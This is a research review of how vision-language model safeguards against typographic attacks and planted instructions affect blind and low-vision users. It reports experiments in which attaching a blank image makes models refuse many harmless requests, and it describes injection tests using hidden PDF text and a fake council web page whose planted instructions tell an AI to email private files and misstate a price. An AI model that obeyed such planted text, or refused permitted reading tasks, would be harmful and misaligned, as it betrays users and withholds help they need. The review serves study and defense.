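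Some evidence from ordinary computer security supports this. *Broken Access* (2026) reports that screen readers often fail to convey small differences between web addresses, which helps a fraudulent address pass for a real one. It also cites research showing that screen readers handle browsers' phishing warnings poorly. Attackers might also target blind people by detecting the browser extensions that some of them use. After sending repeated login requests to a phone, the researchers concluded that a screen-reader user could approve an attacker's request by mistake. None of this establishes how often blind people fall for such attacks.

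In contrast, *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, argues that blind users are less susceptible to phishing emails because most attackers design them for sighted readers. It bases this partly on an experiment with blind people. A misspelled name or strange address that is easy to overlook on a page can be obvious when a screen reader speaks it.

Using an AI model to read text could weaken that advantage. A screen reader speaks the characters it receives, but Lee and colleagues' tests showed that some vision-language models correct misspellings as they transcribe. A model that summarizes a letter can drop the clues. So the findings about phishing emails don't transfer directly to photographs that a model interprets for the user, and none of these studies measured how often blind people accept planted text from such photographs.

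Greater exposure would be a good reason to stop models from obeying embedded instructions and to warn users about text that looks fraudulent. It is a weaker reason to delete text that users need to recognize a scam. Warnings would also have to reach users, and screen readers don't properly convey browsers' phishing warnings.

### What the refusal counts leave out

The diary study comes closest to measuring how often a safety rule keeps text from a blind or low-vision user. GPT-4o declined 28 of the 156 text questions (18%) and 31 of the 393 other questions (8%). Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, who had added no restrictions of their own, attribute most of the text refusals to the model treating the content as potentially sensitive. The model was also inconsistent. It transcribed one participant's letter about salary payments in full but refused to read out similar personal details from another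 participant's mail.

The rate may be lower in an app whose developer tells the model to transcribe text. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) reproduces the standing instructions that researchers extracted from Be My AI. They require the model to transcribe any text word for word if the user asks, and to suggest calling a volunteer when it is unsure of an answer. The app in the diary study gave GPT-4o no such instruction.

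Other research discusses lost information but doesn't count this kind of refusal. *Cripping AI* (2026) warns that guardrails can withhold information BLV people need, such as people's identities and possible risks in private spaces. *VIABLE* sorts bad answers into 11 types, including misread text and omitted visual evidence, but has no separate type for refusals. The survey question about harm was about mistakes, so someone who lost time because an app refused to read a letter had no obvious reason to answer yes.

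Researchers have measured how much BLV people need AI to read text, but none of these studies counts refusals caused by suspicion of embedded instructions. The diary study allows only a rough upper limit. Most of its 28 text refusals concerned sensitive content, so at most 13 of the 156 questions, or 8%, could have been refused for another reason, and the researchers report no refusals that involved suspected instructions.

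That limit applies only to open refusals by a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. If the app had read a letter aloud but skipped one suspicious sentence, the researchers would have classed the answer as "partially correct", the same category as an answer that names only some of the colors in a shirt.

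## Experiments on refusal when a request comes with an image

The diary study couldn't show whether the photographs themselves made GPT-4o more likely to refuse, because nobody typed out the same letters and asked the same questions without a picture. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of attaching an image by sending each typed request to a model twice, once alone and once with a blank white image. Each request was complete without the image, and the image was the same every time, so it contained no information about any particular request. They added no filters or other defenses.

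### The blank-image experiment

Zhang and colleagues used three sets of 100 harmless requests. The neutral set contained ordinary instructions. The borderline set came from OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that sound harmful. The third set, from JailbreakBench, covered the same topics as a set of harmful requests. An AI model, GPT-5 mini, classified each response as a refusal or not, and empty responses counted as refusals. The table gives the refusal rate without the image, then with it.

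| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Same topics as harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

On neutral requests, the image barely changed the refusal rate of three of the four models. On borderline requests, it raised the rate by 51 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 34 for GPT-4o mini and 23 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable change on either set of requests.

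The first sample of borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, because OR-Bench lists its requests by category and the researchers had taken the first 100. They repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of OR-Bench's ten categories. Attaching the image raised refusals by 52 percentage points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 on GPT-4o mini and 35 on Flash-Lite, so the first sample had understated the effect, mainly on Flash-Lite. On GPT-4o mini, 109 of the 300 requests switched from an answer to a refusal when the image was attached, and none switched the other way.

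Refusals rose in every category on all three models, although four of the 30 increases were small enough to be due to chance. For harmless questions about self-harm, refusals rose by 63 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 27 on GPT-4o mini and 37 on Flash-Lite. For privacy, they rose by between 40 and 50 points on all three.

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven open models on their own servers. Qwen3-VL-8B refused about half of the borderline requests without an image, and adding the blank image raised its refusal rate by 28 to 32 points across three runs. It ran without a company filter, so the effect can occur without one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model in the same family, showed no effect, nor did InternVL3-8B or Pixtral-12B. The researchers found no label, such as how much safety training a model had received, that predicted which models would be affected. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*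 (2026), which used prompts with harmful elements, also found that adding an image affected refusal differently across models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Color, size, length and content

An image lengthens a model's input, and the added length alone might make the model refuse more often. An experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B tested this by replacing the image with harmless filler text of about the same length in tokens. The model refused 54% of borderline requests both with no addition and with the longest filler, but 86% with a blank image of the same length.

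Some visual details affected how often models refused. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. On Qwen3-VL-8B, enlarging a blank square from 256 to 1,536 pixels on each side raised the rate by 16 points. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was about the same with every image the researchers tried.

One of the images had a readable typed caption about "a mountain landscape with trees and a river", which was unrelated to any of the requests. Compared with a blank image of the same size, it raised refusals by 28 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 on Flash-Lite and one on GPT-4o mini. Tests with three different captions gave similar results.

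Line drawings without any words had almost the same effect as harmless text. They raised refusals by an average of 24 points on Claude and 25 on Flash-Lite, again compared with a blank image of the same size. On those models, having something visible in the image seems to have mattered more than having words in it.

### Telling the model to ignore the image

Zhang and colleagues tested whether telling a model to ignore a blank image would reduce false refusals. In a system prompt, they told the model that the image was a placeholder with no information about the request, and that it should respond as if the image weren't there. Refusals of borderline requests fell from 64% to 52% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 43% to 36% on GPT-4o mini. They fell from 34% to 28% on Flash-Lite, but that drop could be due to chance. All three rates were still far above the 10% to 13% without an image.

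The blank image alone had hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate, but adding the instruction raised it from 14% to 47%.

To find out why, the researchers removed the image and tried different system prompts on that model. With no system prompt, it refused 14% of the borderline requests. Telling it to respond to the text of the request raised the refusal rate to 24%. Adding that any attached file was a placeholder raised the rate to 40%, although there was no file. Replacing the word "file" with "image" made no real difference.

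This is a problem for developers who want to use a system prompt to protect against embedded instructions. Gong and colleagues' warning did little against their jailbreak, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash results suggest that even a neutral sentence about attachments can cause false refusals. The Gemini experiment didn't test a security warning, which could cause more or fewer false refusals than the neutral sentence did.

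In *VSCBench*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) told models to assess whether a request was safe before answering and to avoid being too strict or too lax. The instruction sometimes made models worse at handling both harmless and harmful requests. Showing them examples of good responses worked better but lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions about images.

### What the extra refusals prevented

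A model that refuses more harmless requests may also refuse more harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests from OR-Bench, written to resemble the borderline set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers to 18 of them without an image and to none with the blank image. The number of harmful answers fell from six to one for GPT-4o mini and from 11 to five for Flash-Lite, though GPT-4o mini's drop could be due to chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number barely changed, from 14 to 13.

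On the three affected models, the image prevented 18, 5 and 6 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests, and caused 51, 34 and 23 additional false refusals per 100 harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how common harmful requests are, which the experiment didn't measure.

The benefit was smallest where the model was already safe. Adding the image reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's harmful answers from two to one out of 100 harmful requests, while its refusals of borderline requests rose by 29 percentage points. The researchers then ran harder tests, disguising some harmful requests as mathematics or computer code. The image lowered the attacks' success rate from 17% to 7% for undisguised requests and from 52% to 40% for requests written as set theory. For requests written as code, the rate rose from 63% to 73%, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

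The same blank image made harmful answers more common on two open models with weaker safety training. The rate rose from 48% to 81% for Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When asked for help with phishing in text alone, one model warned that phishing was illegal before answering, but with the image attached it gave a detailed guide without the warning.

### Could an attached image be a sign of risk?

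Zhang and colleagues argue that the affected models take the shortcut of judging a request partly by its form, when only its content should matter. They also consider a more favorable explanation, which is that people may attach images more often when they ask about sensitive or dangerous things. A model that had learned this pattern would have some reason to be more careful when a request includes an image. The researchers had no data on how people use these models, which they would need to determine whether the pattern exists.

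If an attached image affects refusal because models treat it as a sign of risk, all blank images should have the same effect, but the refusal rate changed with the image's color and size. Telling a model that the image is a meaningless placeholder should also remove the effect, but most of it remained on the three affected models.

These results show that the models' caution matches risk poorly, but not that attachments are unrelated to risk. A model could have learned a real pattern from its training data and still apply it crudely, for example by treating a black square as riskier than a white one. The caption is a particularly weak test of this favorable explanation, because typographic jailbreaks give developers a good reason to make models wary of typed words in a picture.

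Even if the pattern exists among users in general, it would be a poor guide to blind users, who attach photographs because they can't see what is in front of them. Many do so every day, so a rule that treats an attachment as slightly suspicious would apply to almost everything they ask.

### From blank images to food labels and medicine bottles

Unlike a blind user's request, the typed requests in the experiment contained everything the model needed, and the images were irrelevant. The researchers didn't test reading tasks or ordinary photographs. A relevant photograph could make a request look safer. For example, a question about how many tablets to take might seem less worrying beside a photo of a mild painkiller.

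Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also all released newer models than the ones tested. The AI judge may also have counted too many refusals when an image was attached. Rescoring the main results with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar increases, but a comparison with 100 human-labeled responses from a related study couldn't rule out an overcount of up to 16 points. That is too small to explain the largest increases, but it could account for much of the 23-point one.

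Given those limits, most of the affected models would probably read a plain food label as usual, because a question about cooking time resembles the neutral requests. They might refuse a question about a medicine dose, or a request to read a friend's message about self-harm, because these are closer to the borderline requests. Flash-Lite is an exception, because the blank image raised its refusals even on neutral requests. The prediction about medicine is less certain than the one about self-harm, because OR-Bench has a category for self-harm but none for medication.

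### Harmless words in a picture

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) tested a task much closer to reading a label. They put 1,200 harmful instructions into images and made a harmless version of each. For instance, an instruction about making a bomb might become one about making a cake. They then asked 18 models to "Describe the image".

When the instructions were harmless, 17 of the 18 models refused less than 2% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never refused. This is the best evidence that ordinary instructions in an image, such as those on a cake mix, rarely cause open refusals. It doesn't show that the models reported every word, because the judge checked only for refusals and didn't compare the answers with the text.

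The exception was Llama 4 Scout, which failed to give a direct answer about 13% of the time. Ren and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the model trying to follow the instruction in the image instead of describing it. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake with an image containing an instruction to create an open-ended conversation. Training these models to read instructions in images without following them could therefore make them both safer and more useful.

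Harmless questions that sound dangerous are harder. Geng and colleagues started with 450 typed questions. Some were harmful and others were harmless, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. They turned each question into a picture using Gong and colleagues' jailbreak format, which puts a request for a list of steps in a heading. They counted an answer to a harmless question as correct if it contained neither a refusal nor a warning.

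GPT-4o did slightly better with the pictures, rising from 88% to 92% correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 95% to 92%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 69% to 46%. Because the jailbreak format also rewords the questions, the pictures may not have caused the whole drop.

Geng and colleagues also tried splitting the question between the typed message and the image. The user typed "How can I kill the content in the image?" and the image contained the words "a Python process". Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell to 63% on questions of this type. The typed half sounds violent by itself, and only the image shows that the request is harmless. Blind users often have to ask questions this way. Someone who asks "How many of these can I take?" needs the model to read the bottle before it decides whether to answer.

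The benchmark also includes photographs related to health and drugs, with medication doses as the largest topic. On the harmless questions in this group, GPT-4o scored 78%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54%. Ordinary questions about medicine may therefore trigger safety rules more often than questions about food, but the scores don't separate refusals from answers with a needless warning.

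Models with extra safety training scored especially low on harmless questions. VLGuard-7B, an open model trained on examples of safe and unsafe requests with images, answered 73% of the harmless typed questions correctly but only 47% of those in the jailbreak format. A version of SPA-VL, another safety-trained model, fell from 33% to 8%. Both models handled nearly all the harmful questions in the jailbreak format correctly.

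### Harmful words that a user may need to hear

Blind people may also need a model to read out threats and abusive messages. Ren and colleagues' harmful images give some idea of how models respond, although the images contain requests for dangerous information rather than messages to the user. When asked to describe these images, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each refused 70% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14% and GPT-5 3%.

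The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 shows how quickly findings about one model can become outdated. It also suggests that a high refusal rate is the developer's choice, not an unavoidable result of reading text in images. GPT-4.1's refusal rate also rose from 70% to 82% when Ren and colleagues put visual noise behind the text. A blind user's grainy photograph might have a similar effect, but the noise in this experiment was artificial.

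Harmful words in an image can cause a model to refuse an unrelated question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models by pairing harmless typed questions with unrelated images. Some images were blank, some were ordinary photographs and some contained a harmful request as text.

Gemma-4-31B, one of the newest models in the test, refused 2% of the questions with no image, 5% with a blank image, 19% with an ordinary photograph and 32% with the harmful text. Qwen3.5-9B refused 2%, 3%, 11% and 11% in the same four conditions. With the harmful text, refusal rates across all ten models ranged from about 11% to 60%. Blank images raised the rate by less than four percentage points on nine of the ten models, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding about neutral requests.

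The increase with ordinary photographs is harder to interpret. A model asked about one thing and shown a picture of another may reply that the picture doesn't contain the answer, and the judge could count that as a refusal. The same confusion may also have added to the rates for harmful text. Li and colleagues attribute those rates to the models reading the text and reacting as they would to a harmful typed request. Gemma's refusal rate varied with the style of the text, from 32% for plain type to 22% for handwriting and 14% for a poster.

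When an image contains harmful text, Ren and colleagues recommend that the model describe the background, font and layout, warn that the text is harmful, and leave out the specific words, instead of refusing or answering in full. They argue that transcribing harmful text helps to spread it, but they acknowledge that a user may only want to know what is written in an image or may be trying to help someone who has written about self-harm. With the recommended answer, a blind person would learn that a friend's message is worrying but not what the friend wrote.

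## What defenses lose on signs, forms and scanned documents

Companies, libraries and public agencies run software over thousands of scanned pages at a time, and nobody looks at most of the results until they need a particular page. If a filter drops a line from one of those pages, people may find out years later or not at all.

### From a scanned page to a searchable record

An office might scan a supplier's letter that includes the line "Send all payments to account 5530 from June 1". The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common way to turn such a page into text. A layout program marks out the paragraphs, tables and figures, specialized models transcribe each region, and another program may then put the pieces in reading order. If the layout program marks a region incorrectly, the later programs can't easily correct the error.

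The office's software can then extract fields, such as the account number and the start date, and add the text to a search index. *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (2026) warns that transcription errors can carry over into later steps and that converting a page into a single stream of text can lose its layout and table structure.

A security filter that paints over commands in the scan would remove the payment line before transcription, so the account field would stay empty and a search for "5530" would find nothing. If it painted over a column heading in a table, the numbers below would remain but nothing would show what they meant. A transcription model trained to distrust commands might skip the line or reduce it to "payment details have changed". Errors are easier to correct when the filter works on the finished transcript, because the office can keep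 the full transcript and compare it with the filtered one.

The survey also covers newer systems that transcribe only the parts of a page needed to answer a question. In these systems, a filter's mistake would spoil one answer instead of a permanent record, but it could recur whenever someone asked about the same line.

Some software checks extracted fields against the transcript. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a collection of research reviews. A vision-language model transcribed the papers, and a language model extracted details from them. The software left a field blank unless the passage offered as evidence roughly matched the transcript and also passed a check of its meaning.

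If a filter changed the account number after transcription, a check like this could blank the field. If the filter changed the number in the scan itself, the transcript would contain the same wrong number and the check would pass. Staff may notice a blank field but have no reason to question a wrong number that looks normal. None of these three works tested a security filter, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

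### How QuISE edits text, and what it costs

The clearest measurements of what editing does to reading come from tests of QuISE, Lu and colleagues' two-copy editing method from August 2026. QuISE works without access to a model's internals, so a developer can add it to a commercial model. It also doesn't try to decide whether a picture contains an attack. It goes through the same steps for every picture and question:

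1. The vision-language model lists the words it can see, and an OCR program supplies their positions.
2. The model picks out the words that might affect its answer to the user's question.
3. An image-editing program removes those words.
4. The model checks a short list of abstract words and keeps two that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
5. Another program draws the new words into the gaps, which produces two edited copies of the picture.
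6. The model answers the question for each copy. Matching answers count only if they aren't empty or refusals, and a failure at any step also sends QuISE back to the answer for the original picture.

If someone has stuck the word "knife" on a pen and the user asks what the object is, the model should answer "pen" for both copies.

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked pictures. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, from 46.8% to 78.0%. QuISE corrected 74% of the errors the attacks had caused and made wrong 0.8% of the answers that had been right despite the attack. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, which resisted the attacks better without QuISE, rose from 72.7% to 85.8%.

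About four fifths of Qwen's improvement came from one of the three benchmarks, in which a vision-language model wrote misleading words to suit each picture. Accuracy there rose from 17.1% to 63.7%. On the real-world photographs in *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark that puts printed words near objects, Qwen's accuracy was already 89.7% and rose to 98.6%. The defense therefore helps much more against an attacker who chooses the words carefully.

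These results don't cover people who need the text itself. Lu and colleagues tested this use separately, with 1,000 questions about unaltered pictures that the model could answer only by reading. Text-reading retention is a model's score on harmless reading tasks with a defense on, as a percentage of its score with the defense off, so a model that scores 80 points without a defense and 64 with it retains 80%.

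The table compares QuISE on Qwen2.5-VL with versions that make one or three edited copies.

| Method | Accuracy under attack | Text-reading retention |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 46.8% | 100% |
| One edited copy | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Two copies that must agree (QuISE) | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| Three copies, of which two must agree | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| Three copies that must all agree | 77.4% | 83.2% |

Requiring a second copy to agree lowers accuracy under attack by 1.4 percentage points but doubles retention, so it is clearly worth doing. QuISE still reduces the model's reading score by a fifth.

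A developer could easily miss that loss by looking only at two results that make the defense seem almost harmless. QuISE turned no correct answer into a wrong one in 9,006 tests on pictures of aircraft, food and other objects, where the questions didn't depend on text. The harm rate in Lu and colleagues' summary, 0.5% to 1.1%, covers only attacked pictures.

Users would also wait longer for an answer, because the model has to list the words, choose among them, check the replacements and answer the question up to three times.

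### A gate number on an airport sign

Suppose a blind traveler photographs the sign above a departure gate and asks which gate it is. The sign has a large "B14" and, in smaller letters, "Gates B10–B20". The number affects the answer, so an editing defense will select it and replace it, perhaps with the word "concept". The edited picture no longer contains the answer, so even a perfect reader could only guess, name the new word or report that there is no number.

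QuISE often still answers this kind of question correctly because it uses a second copy. One copy might have "concept" where the number was, and the other "method". If the model reads out what it sees, the two answers differ, so QuISE returns to the original picture and answers "B14".

The rescue fails when both copies lead to the same wrong answer. With "B14" gone, the model might answer "B10" twice because of the smaller text, and QuISE would accept it. It might also answer "there is no gate number" twice, which would count as agreement unless the software classed it as a refusal. QuISE keeps the original answer whenever the copies disagree, so apart from random variation, the lost fifth of the reading score must come from matching wrong answers like these.

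Suppose a prankster has taped "B41" beside the real number. If QuISE replaces both numbers and the copies disagree, it falls back on the model's answer to the original sign, which still shows the fake number. This fallback preserves answers that depend on real text, but it also lets the attack through. QuISE would help if the model selected only the fake number in step 2, but the model would first have to identify which number was fake.

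Deleting the text is simpler than editing it but does worse on harmless signs. Lu and colleagues tried painting over the words that QuISE would have edited. On the three open models, deletion came within 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points of QuISE's accuracy under attack, but its text-reading retention was 37 to 42 points lower. Retention on Qwen2.5-VL was roughly 40%, about the same as with a single edit, which can also leave the traveler without the gate number.

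### Warnings, and training to ignore text

A warning in the prompt doesn't alter the picture, but it can still make the model answer wrongly. Lu and colleagues tested a warning that tells the model to check the picture for suspicious text or logos before answering. Under attack, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 52.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell slightly, from 72.7% to 71.9%. Across the four models, between 2.3% and 13.0% of the answers that had been right without the warning became wrong with it.

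In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) measured how such defenses affect reading. They started with photographs paired with questions about text, such as "what numbers are on the signs?", and added questions about objects in the same photographs. They then made attacked versions of the photographs by adding a false word. For questions about text, they placed the false word away from the text containing the answer, so a person could still answer correctly.

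The study compared a prompt and two kinds of extra training on six open models. The prompt tells the model to focus on the objects in the picture and to reason before answering. "Ignore training" used only questions about objects in pictures with false words added. "Mixed training" combined these with questions about text, which required the model to read the real words and disregard the false ones. The table gives the models' accuracy on questions about text in unaltered photographs.

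| Model | No defense | Prompt | Ignore training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5% | 46.1% | 30.3% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.5% | 50.5% | 15.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.6% | 71.4% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.0% | 72.1% | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 65.5% | 70.0% | 58.5% | 81.3% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 72.3% | 71.1% | 35.4% | 68.9% |

Ignore training raised the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about objects in attacked pictures from 51–74% to 95–99%, but LLaVA-1.5-13B kept only 28% of its reading score. Mixed training reached 93–99% on the same attacks, so for most of the models that lost their reading ability, ignore training gave almost no more protection against false words than mixed training did.

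The prompt's effects were harder to predict. On Qwen2.5-VL, it raised accuracy on attacked object questions from 66% to 76%, and text-reading retention was 84%. On Llama-3.2, it improved both resistance and reading. On Qwen3-VL, it made both worse, lowering accuracy on the attacked questions from 72% to 64%. A developer can't assume a prompt tested on one model will work the same way on the next version.

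Waseda and colleagues also tested questions about text in a picture with a false word elsewhere in it, a case very close to the sign with two gate numbers. Qwen2.5-VL answered 78.1% of these questions correctly without a defense, 68.4% with the prompt, and 72.8% with ignore training. Both defenses would therefore leave the traveler worse off even during an attack. Mixed training raised the figure to 85.3%.

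However, mixed training may have taught the models a shortcut. After it, Qwen2.5-VL answered 98.0% of the multiple-choice object questions correctly on unaltered pictures and 99.2% on pictures with the most confusing false words, although an attack shouldn't make questions easier. The false word was always one of the wrong options, so a model could learn to rule out any option that appeared as text in the picture. Most labels in a kitchen are true, and a model using this shortcut would reject them.

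Even so, the results give little reason to think that a model has to read less well to resist false text. *SCAM* also found that vision-language models built on larger language models were harder to mislead, and other benchmarks show that these models read better too. But it cites one study that found the opposite relation between reading and resistance, so a developer can't count on a bigger model to solve the problem.

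Waseda and colleagues also tried training only part of each model. Mixed training of the language model alone worked about as well as training everything. On Qwen2.5-VL, training only the image encoder slightly lowered accuracy on attacked object questions. They conclude that the language model mainly determines when text is used, which counts against defenses that block text inside the encoder.

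### Disabling the parts of an encoder that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) built a defense of that kind in *Dyslexify*. It applies to CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, which cuts a picture into small patches and gathers information from them into a summary of the whole picture. Components called attention heads gather this information, and each head draws more on some patches than on others.

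Hufe and colleagues looked for the heads that carry text by adding words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring how much of each head's attention went to that area. They ranked the heads by this score and tested them in that order, blocking a head's contribution to the summary whenever that improved accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. This disabled 8 to 29 heads, depending on the encoder's size, which was at most about a tenth of the total.

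The five encoders gained 17 to 22 points of accuracy on pictures of common objects with misleading words, and lost less than one point on the same kinds of pictures without added words. Like QuISE's tests on aircraft and food, these tests measure the loss only on pictures where nobody needs to read the text.

Hufe and colleagues then measured how much the defense reduced the encoders' ability to read. They gave the encoders photographs of single words and had them choose the right word from a list. With short lists, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for the smallest encoder and from 63.5% to 51.3% for the least affected one. Across short and longer lists, accuracy fell by about 8 to 30 points, and the encoders kept between 39% and 81% of their original accuracy.

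The Dyslexify paper says its encoders are unsuitable for applications that benefit from reading text. They are meant for cases where the danger of false text outweighs the value of reading it. One example is a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions, which doesn't need to read text but could be led by added words to classify a cancerous mole as harmless. On one set of lesion pictures, Dyslexify raised accuracy under attack from 62.1% to 81.4%.

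Hufe and colleagues tested a much cruder defense, which used an OCR program to find text and then blurred it heavily. On the attacked object pictures, this raised the largest encoder's accuracy from 61.9% to 80.8%, compared with 78.6% for Dyslexify, and it also beat Dyslexify on the other four encoders. It barely affected accuracy on ordinary object pictures, but on a sign it would remove the gate number as thoroughly as deletion does. Song, Han and colleagues found in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) that poor legibility can itself weaken a model's safety behavior, so a lighter blur could backfire.

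Dyslexify changes only the encoder's summary of the picture. Many vision-language models also receive the encoder's output for each patch, and Hufe and colleagues warn that text can reach the language model that way. This limits the protection and may also limit the damage to the model's ability to read, but their word test used CLIP alone, so it doesn't show whether reading is less affected in these models.

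In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on full vision-language models in November. They silenced the text-carrying heads in the encoders of seven models and asked questions about objects in attacked pictures. The Gemma and Qwen models improved by at most 2.4 percentage points and the InternVL models hardly changed, whereas mixed training had raised accuracy by more than 20 points on the same benchmark.

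Liu and colleagues also developed a version that silences a head only when it is unusually active. In five CLIP encoders, this cut the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 percentage point to 0.2. But they defined "unusual" by comparison with pictures that contain no text, so a street sign could trigger the defense as an attack does. The heads they found responded to signs, menus and product labels, and using scrambled letters instead of real words identified nearly the same heads. These heads detect the presence of writing, which doesn't help distinguish a false label from a true one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that silencing them impairs some legitimate reading, but they leave measuring that loss to future work.

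An encoder could also take the user's question into account before it processes the picture. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes one that can represent either the objects in a picture or the words, depending on a typed instruction. Conventional encoders recognized 48% of objects in pictures with misleading text on them, and the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" brought a large improvement. A traveler asking about a gate number would need the opposite instruction. The same encoder could handle both requests, whereas Dyslexify applies the same choice to every picture.

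### Text that sighted readers can't see

All the defenses so far deal with words that anyone with good eyesight could see. Documents and web pages also contain text that never appears on the screen, and attackers hide instructions in it. Much of this text exists for blind readers, so a developer who stripped it all out to stop attacks would also remove text those readers need.

The clearest case is a searchable scan, which is a photograph of a page with a layer of invisible text that an OCR program has placed over it. The PDF format allows such text. People search and copy from this layer, and screen readers read it aloud. W3C's guidance on accessible PDFs recommends running OCR on scanned documents for this reason. If a filter removed the invisible text from a scanned contract, the page would look the same to a sighted reader, but a screen reader would have no text to read.

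Web pages have several kinds of text for screen readers. Alt text describes a picture, and W3C's accessibility guidelines require a text alternative for images that convey information. Designers also label buttons that show only an icon, such as "Search" for a magnifying glass. They often shrink these labels to a single pixel so that screen readers can announce them without the text disturbing the design.

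*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) shows why developers might want to strip hidden text anyway. It describes a test with two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. One had extra material in its text layer, including a sixth problem, a request for the name of the AI model and a request involving a cryptographic signature. The AI assistants Claude and Codex each received both versions, with instructions to prepare a complete answer sheet.

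Both assistants solved the hidden sixth problem and noted that it wasn't part of the printed quiz. Neither complied with the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity. Howard recorded only one run per assistant and version, so the test shows that hidden text can change an assistant's work but not how often it does.

A blind student with a screen reader might well hear six questions while the rest of the class saw five, with nothing to indicate that the sixth was hidden. The student would need the note that both assistants added. Stripping invisible text would also work for this PDF, because the five real questions were visible text. In a scanned copy of the same quiz, the text that a screen reader reads would all be invisible, so the rule would remove the five real questions along with the sixth.

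A developer could instead run OCR on the page as it appears and compare the result with the text layer. If nobody has tampered with the scan, the two should roughly match, while a planted sixth problem would match nothing in the picture. Old scans often have mistakes in their text layers, so the comparison would produce some false alarms. If the software marked mismatched lines but still read them aloud, a false alarm would delay the listener by a few seconds rather than make them miss a paragraph.

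Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested a web page. In September he published a fake council page about garbage collection and put six instructions on it for any AI system that read it. They told the system to do things such as email private files to an outside address and say that a £52 service was free. He placed them in:

- a comment in the page's code
- a block that browsers don't display
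- white text on a white background
- the alt text of an image
- a one-pixel element with a mark that tells screen readers to skip it
- a visible note to AI assistants

The programs that extracted the page's text dropped the comment and the alt text. The other four instructions reached the AI system as ordinary text, mixed in with the collection days. Saxton asked about the service in three ways, including through an agent that could send email and write files. Each time, the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. His system has a separate control that prevents an agent from writing, sending or running anything after it has read a page, but these tests never triggered it. This was one person's test of one system, and Saxton doesn't rely on the model to recognize the next attack.

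The extraction programs drop alt text, though nobody set out to block it. They keep the text between a page's tags, and alt text is inside the image tag. A blind person whose assistant reads a page through such a program loses the descriptions that the page's author wrote for blind people. The assistant could describe the images itself if it received them, but it might not know that the woman in a photograph is the council's treasurer.

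A narrower rule would strip only the text that neither sighted people nor screen-reader users receive. On Saxton's page, that would remove the comment, the undisplayed block and the one-pixel element, which differs from a legitimate button label only because it is marked for screen readers to skip. This rule would still need exceptions, because some pages use undisplayed text to label other elements, and menus and answers to common questions may stay undisplayed until someone opens them. It would also leave the white text, the alt text and the visible note in place, so the system would need another protection against obeying them.

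## False alarms from detectors that scan screenshots

A detector only classifies a screenshot as harmless or as an attack, and the system around it determines what happens next. The harm from a false alarm depends partly on why the model received the screenshot.

People sometimes share screenshots to get help. Suppose a window pops up with the words "Your session has expired. Click here and enter your password", and someone sends a screenshot of it to ask whether it is genuine. The model needs to read those words to answer, so it can't help if a detector blocks the image. Blind people ask for this kind of help too, as some participants in the diary study did when a screen reader failed.

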